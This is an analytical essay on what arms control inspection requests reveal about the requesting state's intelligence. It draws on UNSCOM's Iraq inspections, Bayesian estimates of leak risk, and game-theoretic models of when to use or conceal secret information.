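# What arms control inspectors' requests reveal about the inspecting state's intelligence

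## Inspection requests and the intelligence behind them

An inspection request is a demand to visit a named place, or examine a named activity, under an arms control agreement or a United Nations Security Council resolution. States use these requests to check whether a rival is keeping to agreed limits on its weapons, and they often rely on secret intelligence to choose where inspectors should look. If a clerk at a fertiliser company tells a foreign intelligence service that the company keeps nerve gas in one of its forty warehouses, and the foreign government asks inspectors to open that warehouse the next morning, the clerk's own government has reason to suspect a leak and can start looking for its source.

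James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar, argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) that national intelligence agencies are better than international inspectors at finding the first signs of hidden activity. Governments take their suspicions to inspectors because inspectors have the legitimacy to visit the site and look. Acton notes that arms control agreements generally allow states to share intelligence with inspectors, but the practice remains controversial.

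### Who inspects, and who may ask

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute dates from 1956, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It carried out its first field inspection in 1962 (IAEA 2022, foreword to the *Safeguards Glossary*), and in 1972 it began concluding comprehensive safeguards agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) started work on 29 April 1997, the day the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force.

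Two further bodies dealt only with Iraq. After the Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) through resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear programme. According to the United Nations, UNSCOM had sent more than 250 inspection missions by the end of 1998. It relied heavily on governments, which lent it experts, aircraft and equipment worth about twice its cash needs.

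On 17 December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). When the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in June 2007, it asked the Secretary-General to keep strict control of any information that member states had provided in confidence (United Nations, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*, 2007). Iraq's weapons programmes had ended long before, but the states that had supplied the information still had sources to protect.

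Most inspections involve no tip. A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site, made on a schedule or under a standing selection rule, without any accusation. The inspectorate picks the site, so no state requests the visit. The American Chemical Society counts over 5,500 OPCW inspections in more than 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014, and describes the routine ones as cooperative events.

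Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member that suspects another of a violation demand a short-notice visit, called a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes on Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. As of 2021, no member had ever demanded a challenge inspection.

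The IAEA itself can request a special inspection when the information a state has supplied, together with the results of routine visits, is not enough for the agency to do its job. A government with secret information about a hidden nuclear site can pass it to the agency and press for action, but it cannot order the visit. UNSCOM's powers were wider than any of these. It could designate any site in Iraq and go there without notice, so every request was formally UNSCOM's own, whoever had supplied the tip. The term "requesting state" therefore has to cover both the state that asks for an inspection and the state that supplied the information behind it.

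All these rights depend on the inspected state letting the team in. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's key nuclear facilities since Israel and the United States attacked the country in June 2025, as Arab News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### What an inspected state can learn from a request

Intelligence services try to protect their "sources and methods", meaning the people, devices and techniques they use to get information. *Secrets in Global Governance*, by the political scientists Carnegie and Carson, describes what a government risks when it discloses information from each type of source. If it releases the transcript of an intercepted call, the target changes how it communicates. If it passes on what an informant said, the informant may be expelled, imprisoned or killed. If it publishes a satellite photograph, the target learns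 that somebody is watching the site and can move or cover the equipment.

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is their best-documented example. The United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which rallied opinion at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. But in March 1963 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) predicted in a memorandum that the Soviets "will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future", and the agency's director wrote that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

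An inspection request reveals less than a published photograph because it does not include the evidence. It still reveals something about what the requesting state knows, suspects, and can measure.

The more precise an inspection request is, the more it reveals about the requesting state's intelligence. A request for one of forty warehouses that look alike from outside suggests that the state has a source on the inside or a very good sensor. A request that names a room, a date or a document narrows the possible sources further. The inspected state also knows what is in the warehouse, which the requesting state does not. If the warehouse is empty, the inspected state learns from the request that its rival's information is wrong or out of date.

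A request to inspect all forty fertiliser warehouses reveals much less about any source than a request to inspect one. But the inspected state can still infer that its rival suspects the fertiliser industry and probably cannot narrow things down further. It may also get a hint of which industries the rival has not thought about. If the inspected state has something to hide, knowing what its rival suspects is almost as useful as knowing the name of an informant.

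The equipment and access a state requests can reveal what it is able to measure. If inspectors ask to swab a floor that workers scrubbed a year earlier, the site's owner can infer that some laboratory expects to find traces that old. Sometimes the monitoring state has to disclose its capabilities deliberately. Jane Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a state worried about espionage will want proof that a monitoring device collects only the agreed data, and that the other side may have to explain how the device works to provide that proof.

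The inspected state sees only the request and has to guess what prompted it. A request based on a lucky guess can look exactly like one based on a spy's report.

### What inspectors learn: the transparency–security trade-off

An inspection reveals secrets of both the inspecting state and the inspected state. Scholars have worked out the theory most fully for what inspectors learn about the inspected state, which is what worries that state.

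In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, when an agreement could in principle produce the same outcome without the expense of arming. They argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can prove its good faith by letting inspectors see enough. But inspectors see other things too, and a team that visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may learn information that would make the base easier to attack.

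Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. The state that might arm can stay closed, which leaves its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection, which raises the chance that the rival will detect any cheating. A viable deal must then meet two conditions:

- The transparency requirement: the chance of detection must be high enough that arming in secret does not pay.
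- The security requirement: inspections must not expose so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep to the deal.

The need for transparency sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the need for security sets a maximum. No deal is possible when the minimum exceeds the maximum. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state would lose nothing by allowing as much monitoring as necessary.

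The two requirements conflict more sharply when a state keeps other secrets near the thing it has promised to limit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would need to enter many military bases, where the state keeps other secrets.

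They test the theory on three historical cases. They argue that in Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the inspections that could have satisfied Washington would also have exposed how Saddam Hussein protected himself, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because nobody could verify such limits without inspections and Britain did not want inspectors. The Admiralty admitted in 1932 that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

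The clearest comparison comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on intermediate-range missiles in one round of talks and signed an agreement in the next. In the first round (1980–83), the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round (1985–87), the Americans asked for access to a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military power.

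The Iraqi case is harder to settle. Other scholars hold that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, did so at modest cost. But that team worked under military occupation, with no regime left to refuse it entry, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam ruled. Coe and Vaynman also calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, and the trade-off may explain much less of the total.

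### What the inspected state learns: the disclosure dilemma

Coe and Vaynman assume that opening a state to inspection never leaves the monitoring state worse off in a later conflict. That is reasonable for their question, but it does not hold for a government that asks to see a particular warehouse, because the request may expose an informant there, such as a clerk, and the government may then lose that source.

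This government faced a disclosure dilemma, a choice between exposing the violation and protecting the sources and methods that revealed it. By Carnegie and Carson's definition, a state faces this dilemma only if it stands to gain from showing that another has broken the rules (an incrimination benefit) and stands to lose if others change their behaviour in response (an adaptation cost). Germany incurred an adaptation cost during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, when it released drone photographs. The pictures alerted Serbian leaders, who went back to the mass graves and destroyed them to scatter the evidence.

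The dilemma arises only when both conditions hold. A state has no reason to expose a close ally, for example, and it loses little by revealing a satellite that the target already knows about or cannot afford to evade by moving its programme underground. Removing the sensitive details does not usually solve the problem, because states have reasons to lie about their rivals, and an accusation without its evidence is easy to dismiss.

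Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, propose as a remedy an international organisation that can receive secret intelligence, check it, and publish only its conclusions, and they test the idea on the IAEA. For inspection requests this can only be part of the answer, because even if the inspectorate keeps the tip secret, the inspected state can see where its vehicles stop.

A state that holds a secret and wants it checked therefore has several decisions to make, roughly in this order:

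1. What would the request give away, and is the inspection worth that price? The answer depends on how the other side reads requests, and Iraq's reading of UNSCOM's visits is the fullest record of that.
2. When should it act? The United States and its allies had to decide this before they disclosed Iran's enrichment site at Fordow in 2009.
3. Which channel should carry the tip, and how far can the state trust the inspectorate to guard it?
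4. How should it word the request, and how narrowly should it draw the site?
5. Can it hide the visit among routine or random inspections, so that the inspected state has an innocent explanation for the choice?
6. What should it conclude if the inspectors find nothing?

A government that wants to test a rival's AI model faces similar decisions. It must choose which capabilities to examine, and its choice may reveal what it fears. It must decide how much skill to use in drawing out the model's best performance, since that skill may reveal how advanced its own AI work is. It must also find out whether it can run the tests in a way that reveals less.

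## Estimating what a request gives away, and whether to make it

Before requesting an inspection, a state needs to consider what the other side could infer from the request. The inspected state can compare the requested visit with what it has hidden, when it last moved those items, and whom it told.

### The clues

| Clue | What the inspected state may infer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
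| The site | If something secret is there, somebody may have talked | The site is large, well known or next on a schedule |
| How exactly the request names it | A room number points to a person who has been inside, map coordinates to a satellite | Inspectors copied the name from an old declaration |
| The time | A visit the morning after a delivery suggests a source who reports within hours | The team's aircraft was free that day |
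| Equipment and experts | Ground-penetrating radar suggests a tip about something buried | The team carries the same kit everywhere |
| The questions | A question about one storekeeper suggests that his name has reached a foreign government | His signature is on papers the plant handed over |
| The omissions | A team that walks past the next building probably knows nothing about it | The team ran out of daylight |

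Cover is anything that supplies an explanation of the kind in the right-hand column. The requesting state can arrange some of it easily, for instance by sending the same kit and the same mix of experts on every visit. Omissions are harder to manage. If a state asks about six sites in a valley and ignores the seventh, the owner of the seventh can infer that his secret is probably safe. The state can avoid this only by asking about places that do not interest it.

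### A worked example

An example with invented figures can show how much one visit gives away. A country has 500 sites where it could plausibly hide chemical weapons, and one of them holds a hidden store. Inspectors make 20 visits a year to sites picked at random. The government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody has leaked the store's location. If there has been a leak, it puts the probability of a visit to the store within the year at 0.8. If there has been none, inspectors will come only by luck, with probability 20/500, or 0.04.

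Then a team turns up at the store. By Bayes' rule, the government's new estimate of the chance of a leak is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.08 / 0.116 ≈ 69 per cent.

A visit is twenty times as likely with a leak as without one (0.8 against 0.04), so it multiplies the odds of a leak by twenty. If inspectors return the next year, and that visit is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds by twenty again and raises the estimated probability of a leak to about 98 per cent.

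A year without a visit lowers the estimate from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. So a requesting state that does not act on a tip makes its source safer than before, as long as the other side expects it to act on tips.

Some of these assumptions matter much more than others:

| Change to the example | Chance of a leak after one visit |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A tipped-off state is certain to send inspectors (1.0 instead of 0.8) | 74% |
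| A tipped-off state often holds back (0.3 instead of 0.8) | 45% |
| The government starts out trusting its people (1% prior) | 17% |
| The government starts out suspicious (30% prior) | 90% |
| All 20 visits go to 50 prominent sites, and the store is one of them | 18% |
| There are ten stores, a leak would concern one, and a visit to any of them raises the alarm | 22% |
| The visit falls in the one week in ten when the weapons are there, and a tipped-off team would always choose such a week | 96% |

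The exact value of 0.8 hardly matters near the top of its range. The result depends most on how often inspectors would have come anyway, and so on how they choose sites. A visit to a store at a famous chemical works reveals little, because inspectors might well have gone there anyway. But if they never visit dairies at random, a single visit to a store in a dairy may be enough to prove a leak. Extra random visits help by making it more likely that inspectors would have come without a tip.

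The government's prior suspicion matters nearly as much, and the requesting state can only guess at it from how this particular government interprets visits. A government that suspects spying everywhere, as Iraq's probably did under Saddam Hussein, may start with a suspicion near 30 per cent or well above it.

Independence is the weakest assumption in the example. Inspectors often return to a site because the first visit left them with questions, which can happen without a leak. If an untipped team had an even chance of coming back, the second visit would raise the estimate only from 69 to about 78 per cent.

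### From a leak to a person

Once the inspected state believes there was a leak, it will want to know who is responsible. The danger to an informant depends on how many other people could have told the same secret. Suppose, for simplicity, that any leak must have come from a person and that everyone who knew is equally suspect. If 200 people knew about the store, then after the first visit in the example, the probability that any given one of them was the source is about a third of one per cent, compared with 17 per cent if only four people knew.

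Several requests together narrow the list of possible informants faster. In a company with 500 employees, 30 people might have known the fact behind one request and 25 the fact behind another. If job and department had nothing to do with who knew what, chance alone would put one or two people on both lists. An informant who supplied both facts is on both lists, along with very few other people. Neither request was especially revealing by itself, so the requesting state has to keep track of everything it has ever used from the same person.

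In one respect, the arithmetic overstates the informant's safety. A government willing to punish innocent people can arrest all four suspects. It can also tell each of them a different false location and see where the inspectors go.

The clerks are safer if a satellite could have seen the store or an intercepted call could have mentioned it, because those explanations then account for part of the 69 per cent. A requesting state can therefore considerably reduce the risk to its informant by waiting until more people know the secret, or until it has a second source for the same fact.

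### Using a secret now or keeping it

Waiting is also risky, since the informant may lose the job or the inspected state may move the weapons. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod analyzes the general form of this choice. He treats spies, double agents, cracked codes and new weapons as resources that their owner can use to surprise an opponent, but usually only at the risk of revealing them. Whether the owner should take that risk now or save the resource for a more important occasion depends on the current stakes, the stakes likely to come up later, and the chance that the resource survives until then.

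Axelrod illustrates the problem with a dice game in which each roll sets the stakes and the player decides whether to act on it or wait for a better one. A player who always acts on the first roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more earns $8.25, the highest average possible. Waiting for a five or more earns only $6, and holding out for a six loses $3. These figures match a game in which a player who waits loses the number rolled, in dollars, and a player who acts wins twice that number. The best policy in Axelrod's model is always to act once the stakes reach some threshold, although he notes that this may not hold in a broader class of models where one situation leads into the next.

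British intelligence followed something like this policy in the Second World War. It controlled a network of German agents in Britain, and its aim, as HistoryNet quotes it, was "to mislead the enemy on a big scale at the appropriate moment", which was D-Day. Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* describes how the agents' reports helped to convince Hitler that the landings would come at the Pas de Calais instead of Normandy. The German air raid on Coventry is a well-known but doubtful example of the dilemma. One author whom Axelrod cites claims that Britain deliberately left the city exposed to protect Ultra, its reading of German ciphers, but two historians of intelligence dispute that.

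Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, restate the model for secret flaws in a rival's computers, and their version is easy to apply to an informant. It needs four quantities:

- s, the stakes today, which the owner knows, while knowing only the odds of various stakes in future
- S, the chance that the resource is still usable next year if the owner uses it now ("stealth")
- P, the chance that it is still usable next year if the owner leaves it alone ("persistence")
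- w, the discount on gains that come a year later, for example 0.9

The owner picks a threshold T and uses the resource whenever s is at least T. If G(T) is the average gain on those occasions, the value V of the resource is

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

The first part covers the years when the owner uses the resource and the second part the years when it waits. Comparing the two brackets gives a simple test for any particular year. The owner should act if

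s ≥ w(P − S)V.

P − S is the extra danger that comes from using the source. An informant who is likely to be caught soon anyway, or who has good cover, adds little to the right-hand side, so the state should use what he knows, even for something minor.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, w is 0.9, and an unexposed informant has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another year. If a request cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the best threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's tables is three and the informant's value is 4.29. If the request cuts it only to 70 per cent, the state should use him every time, and his value is 9.46. Better cover more than doubles his value by letting the state use him more often.

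In international affairs a few events matter far more than the rest, which favours waiting. Axelrod and Iliev model this by replacing stakes of 1 to 6 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Under the original stakes, the state whose informant has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving a request should act on any of the top four. Under the new ones, it should wait for one of the top two. If the stakes never vary, waiting is pointless. Axelrod observes that the designers of a treaty can sometimes make its stages about equally important, so that neither side ever gains by surprising the other. This would also give a state little reason to save its informant for a later stage.

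Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have found and repaired. It was also well hidden, and the stakes were high. All three conditions favour early use, and the attackers apparently did use it early. But Axelrod and Iliev estimated these conditions after the attack, so the case illustrates how to apply the model and is weak evidence that governments reason this way.

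The model fits inspection requests imperfectly, for at least three reasons. First, it allows for only one lifetime per tip, but a source and the material he reports can remain in place for different lengths of time. The clerk may stay in his job for ten years, while the drums he reported may leave the warehouse within days. Waiting protects the clerk, but the drums may be gone by the time inspectors arrive, and the inspection may then expose him without finding anything.

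Axelrod also assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether the owner acts. But a hidden weapons programme grows while its rivals stay silent, so a state that waits for higher stakes may be contributing to the increase.

Inspections mostly happen in peacetime, when important events are rare. Axelrod, crediting a colleague, points out that if a source runs the same risk every year, whatever happens, then in a long peace much of its life passes between important events. The owner then has reason to use it up on less important things, such as influencing what weapons the other side buys. A request to inspect a suspicious warehouse may be one such use.

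### Repeated games and the price of using what one knows

Axelrod's model treats the opponent as a hazard that either destroys the resource or does not. A real opponent watches, learns a little from each request and adjusts. The theory that deals with this began as work on disarmament. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns wrote it between 1965 and 1968 under contract to the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and published it as a book, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, in 1995. The mathematician Sylvain Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, gives the original reports' agency numbers (ST/80, ST/116 and ST/143) and says that the Princeton firm Mathematica prepared them. The earliest chapter is titled "Game Theoretic Aspects of Gradual Disarmament".

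In Hart's *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (2005), Aumann recalled how the idea arose. The firm's second project for the agency concerned the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. He and Maschler were struck that the talks were repeated and that neither side knew how many weapons the other held. Any American proposal might affect what the Soviets believed about American weapons, and so what they did in later rounds.

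The basic model has two players with exactly opposed interests. Chance picks one of two situations, and only one player learns which. They then play the same game repeatedly, and each sees the other's moves. The following story about an informant is added here to illustrate one of Aumann and Maschler's examples. A requesting state has an informant in plant A or plant B, with even odds, and its rival does not know which. In each round, the state asks about one plant and the rival clamps down on one plant. The state gains 1 only if it asks about the plant where its informant works and the rival clamps down on the other.

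| | Informant in A, rival guards B | Informant in A, rival guards A | Informant in B, rival guards B | Informant in B, rival guards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State asks about A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State asks about B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If they play once, the state should ask about the right plant. The rival has to guess which plant to guard, so the state earns 1/2 on average. If they play for years, the same policy earns nothing after the first round, because the rival sees which plant the state asked about and guards it from then on. If the state instead ignores what it knows and tosses a coin each round, it asks about the right plant half the time. The rival guards the wrong plant half the time, so the state earns 1/4 a round on average for as long as the game lasts. Renault (2018) confirms in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a survey with the same title as the book, that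 the state cannot do better in the long run.

So in this game the state does best by acting as if it did not have the secret. If both sides know that the game will end, the state can do slightly better by tossing a coin in every round but the last, then asking about the right plant when the rival no longer has time to react. This matches Axelrod's advice about a source that will soon be lost anyway.

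With other payoffs, full disclosure is best. In another of the survey's examples, the informed player loses 1 if he makes the wrong move for the situation and the opponent happens to choose a particular reply, and otherwise the payoff is zero. He loses 1/4 a round if he ignores his knowledge and nothing if he uses it, because the opponent learns the truth from the first move but can do nothing with it. The nearest equivalent in arms control is a violation too big to move, seen by a satellite that everyone knows about.

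The most interesting example rewards partial disclosure. The opponent has three replies:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A, informed player plays Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Situation A, informed player plays Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Situation B, informed player plays Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Situation B, informed player plays Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who is sure of the situation loses nothing, because they can choose reply 2 in A and reply 1 in B. One who thinks A and B are equally likely can choose reply 3, where the gains and losses cancel out. Telling everything and telling nothing are therefore both worth zero to the informed player.

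The informed player does better by making his opponent think one situation is more likely without being certain. At the start, he randomly picks a move, which he then repeats forever. In situation A he picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in situation B he reverses those odds. An opponent who sees Top then assigns probability 3/4 to situation A. With reply 2 the opponent loses 1 a round on average, because situation B is still possible. The opponent also loses 1 with reply 3, and loses 3 with reply 1. No reply avoids a loss any more, and the informed player earns 1 a round.

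A single result covers all three games. Write p for the probability that the opponent gives to situation A, and u(p) for what the informed player would earn per round if he never used his knowledge. Then his long-run value per round is

v(p) = cav u(p),

where cav u, the "concavification" of u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. On a graph, it is the line that a string would follow if someone pulled it tight over the top of the curve. Written out,

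cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where Σ λₛ pₛ = p, Σ λₛ = 1 and every λₛ ≥ 0.

The informed player can send signals that split his opponent's belief p into several new beliefs pₛ, which occur with probabilities λₛ. He can choose any split in which the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average to p. From then on he reveals nothing more and earns u(pₛ). The most he can earn on average is the highest weighted average of u(pₛ) over all such splits.

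The 500-site example contains this kind of split. The government began with a 10 per cent suspicion. There is a 0.116 probability of a visit, which would raise the suspicion to 69 per cent, and a 0.884 probability of a year without one, which would lower it to about 2 per cent. The average, weighted by these probabilities, is still 10 per cent.

| Example, at even odds | Never use the secret | Always use it | Best policy | What the best policy discloses |
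|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Nothing |
| Harmless disclosure | −1/4 | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Three replies | 0 | 0 | 1 | Part |

The choice between them depends on the shape of u. In the two-plants game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so no split helps. In the harmless-disclosure game, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is convex, so the string runs straight from p = 0 to p = 1. Aumann summed up the theory for Hart by saying that, in the long run, "you cannot use information without revealing it".

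### Where real inspections depart from the model

That maxim holds when the rival sees every move. Aumann and Maschler also studied games where each player receives only a partial signal of what the other did. In those games, as Sorin explains, not using a secret is different from not revealing it, and what matters is not revealing it. The requesting state can therefore sometimes act on a tip unobserved, for example by pointing a satellite at the warehouse before asking to inspect it.

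The theorem also describes a very long game. According to Sorin, the informed player can earn more than cav u(p) per round over n rounds, but by at most a constant divided by the square root of n. This excess is negligible over thousands of rounds. But an informant may supply enough information for only five requests, and in so short a game the short-term gain from simply using what he knows can be a large part of the total.

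Secrets change over time, but the basic model keeps the situation fixed. If the informant in the two-plants game moved at random before every round, the rival could learn nothing about the current round from earlier requests, and the state could use its knowledge every time and earn 1/2 a round. Between that extreme and a fixed secret, the best strategy can depend on exactly how likely the situation is to change. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (Bressaud and Quas, 2014) studies a game in which the situation stays the same from one round to the next with some fixed probability. It proves that a known strategy is optimal when that probability is anywhere between 0.5 and about 0.719, and that it has stopped being optimal by about 0.733. No government can estimate how quickly its secrets change that precisely. In some games, though, the best strategy is the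 same whether or not the situation changes. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) shows that with u(p) = −p(1 − p), revealing everything at every stage is still best when the situation changes.

In an inspection, both sides have secrets. Aumann and Maschler found that when each player knows something the other does not, an infinitely repeated game may have no value, meaning no single payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold him to. The formula for games in which only one player has a secret therefore no longer applies.

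The two sides also have some interests in common. A state that has kept its promises may be glad to learn what its accuser suspects, because it can then clear the matter up, and the accuser may be glad to have told it. Their fifth chapter covers games with some common interest, and *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* extends the analysis to players who discount the future. If the players are patient, then for any equilibrium payoff there is an equilibrium with nearly the same payoff in which the informed player reveals his information in a limited number of steps. This gives some support to revealing a suspicion gradually, though it does not show which steps a government should take.

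The model also assumes that the rival knows the requesting state's policy, including the odds in any lottery, because the rival needs this to calculate how far a request should shift its beliefs. A real government relies on habit, rumour and past visits, so it may mistake a lucky request for evidence of a leak, or miss a real leak.

The requesting state may also fail to carry out its own best policy. In *Using or hiding private information*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2013) had people play simple games of this kind in a laboratory. The value of private information did not always match the theory, but it behaved broadly as predicted. An earlier version of the study, *Using or Hiding Private Information* (2011), reports that this value was never negative, that it fell as the number of rounds grew, and that players could not ignore the information completely when that was the best policy. Officials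 who have read an informant's report may likewise fail to choose sites as if they had not read it.

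## How Iraq read UNSCOM's inspections

In May 1991, Iraq accepted the most intrusive inspections any government had faced. UNSCOM and the IAEA had the right to go anywhere but had to decide where to look, and Iraqi officials studied each decision to work out what had prompted it. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996) is an early account of this. Tucker had been an UNSCOM inspector, so he saw events from the inspectors' side, and he wrote seven years before the American invasion made Iraq's files available.

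### The calutrons, June 1991

David Kay, who led the second IAEA team to visit Iraq after the Gulf War, in June 1991, told the Frontline documentary *Spying on Saddam* that the first team had found everything Iraq declared and that senior agency officials wanted to pronounce the country compliant. Kay's team had a tip about large saucer-shaped objects in satellite photographs, which American analysts could not identify until a human source helped explain them. They were the electromagnets of calutrons, machines that separate isotopes by weight and can enrich uranium for a bomb. The technique dated from the 1940s, and hardly any American photo-interpreters knew it.

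For a week Kay's team followed the IAEA's pre-war practice and told the Iraqis each day which area it wanted to see the next day. The Iraqis kept the inspectors out and moved the equipment. Tucker describes how the Iraqis trucked the calutrons from the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha to a barracks at Abu Ghraib. The inspectors glimpsed the trucks but were refused entry to the barracks, and the trucks had gone by the time the inspectors got in. American satellites followed the convoy to a military transport depot in Fallujah. UNSCOM's headquarters in New York passed the location to the team over a secure link, and the inspectors arrived just as the trucks were leaving.

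Kay seems to be describing the same arrival when he recalls a base commander who had no orders to admit the team. The commander let four inspectors climb a water tower inside the gate, and from there they saw a cloud of dust as the transporters drove out the back. Photo-interpreters had assured Kay that the base had no rear entrance. Some inspectors drove around to catch up with the transporters. Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, but the team came away with photographs.

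The inspectors had failed to get into one base in time, then arrived at another just as the same trucks were leaving it. Iraq could hardly attribute this to luck; overhead surveillance or an insider had tracked the convoy. Iraqi officers already knew a lot about American satellites because Washington had shared imagery with them during their war with Iran in the 1980s. At Fallujah, they probably learned that Washington would pass on what it saw quickly enough for inspectors to act on it. The satellites also gave the human source some cover, since they offered another explanation for what the inspectors knew. Tucker does not report that Iraq ever identified the source.

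On 30 June, two days after the inspectors took the photographs, Iraq formed a High Level Committee under Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, to deal with the weapons and material it had kept back. On 7 July the committee decided to declare the nuclear programme, and Iraq did so the same day. UNSCOM understood that the committee also decided to destroy other banned items in secret. UNSCOM gave this account, based partly on Iraq's own admissions, in a 1998 briefing that appears in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008). According to the Iraq Survey Group's final report (2004), Saddam Hussein himself gave the order for the secret destruction to Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of his arms programmes, in July, after inspections had proved unexpectedly thorough.

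*Deception Activities*, which the Federation of American Scientists compiled from UNSCOM's reports, shows that Iraq declared 48 operational missiles but kept back 85, along with more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. Iraq kept no written or visual record of the weapons' destruction. In 1997 it explained to the Security Council that it had not expected to have to prove the destruction to anybody. So the visit to Fallujah exposed the nuclear programme, but it also helped prompt Iraq to destroy much of the evidence about its other weapons. UNSCOM spent the next seven years trying to reconstruct that evidence.

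### The Agriculture Ministry, July 1992

On 5 July 1992 UNSCOM asked to search the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad because it had a tip that the building held documents on Iraq's ballistic missiles. Iraq refused for 17 days, then allowed a full inspection after the Security Council threatened military action.

Like the dairy in the 500-site example, the Agriculture Ministry was a place that inspectors would hardly have picked at random. It was an unlikely place to keep missile papers, so Iraq could easily infer that someone had told the inspectors about them. In a letter that the United Nations (1996) circulated, Iraq counted only two requests to enter a ministry's headquarters between May 1991 and March 1996, and this was the first.

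Iraq also had more than two weeks to act on the inference, and a later case suggests it needed much less. In March 1996 a team looking for missile documents waited 18 hours outside the Ministry of Irrigation. Inside, the inspectors found a burning incinerator. Asked about it by reporters, Iraq's ambassador to the United Nations replied that every building has some kind of smoke coming out. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, admitted that any incriminating papers had probably not survived the delay.

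A requesting state can therefore reveal its intelligence without learning whether it was correct. If inspectors wait outside for days, they cannot tell whether an empty filing cabinet means the tip was wrong or Iraq removed the files. Iraq had little reason to let them in sooner. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the worst that Saddam expected from delaying a team while his people cleaned a site was more sanctions and very limited military strikes.

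### Declarations that followed the inspectors' knowledge

Iraq had to list its banned weapons and the places where it made and kept them. UNSCOM sent the lists to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out. When inspectors confronted Iraq with proof of such a site, it made a partial admission and called it complete. The team chief of an early missile inspection had told his inspectors to expect this, advising them that the Iraqis cooperated "when confronted with evidence", according to a declassified American log on the Pentagon's GulfLINK (1997) website.

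Tucker noticed that Iraqi officials tried to gauge how much the inspectors knew, declared that much, and left out the rest. As a result, their declarations came to resemble Western intelligence assessments over time. This agreement did not independently confirm the assessments, because a government's tip had shaped the inspectors' questions, which had then shaped Iraq's declaration. A government that compared the declarations with its own assessments might still conclude that its intelligence was complete.

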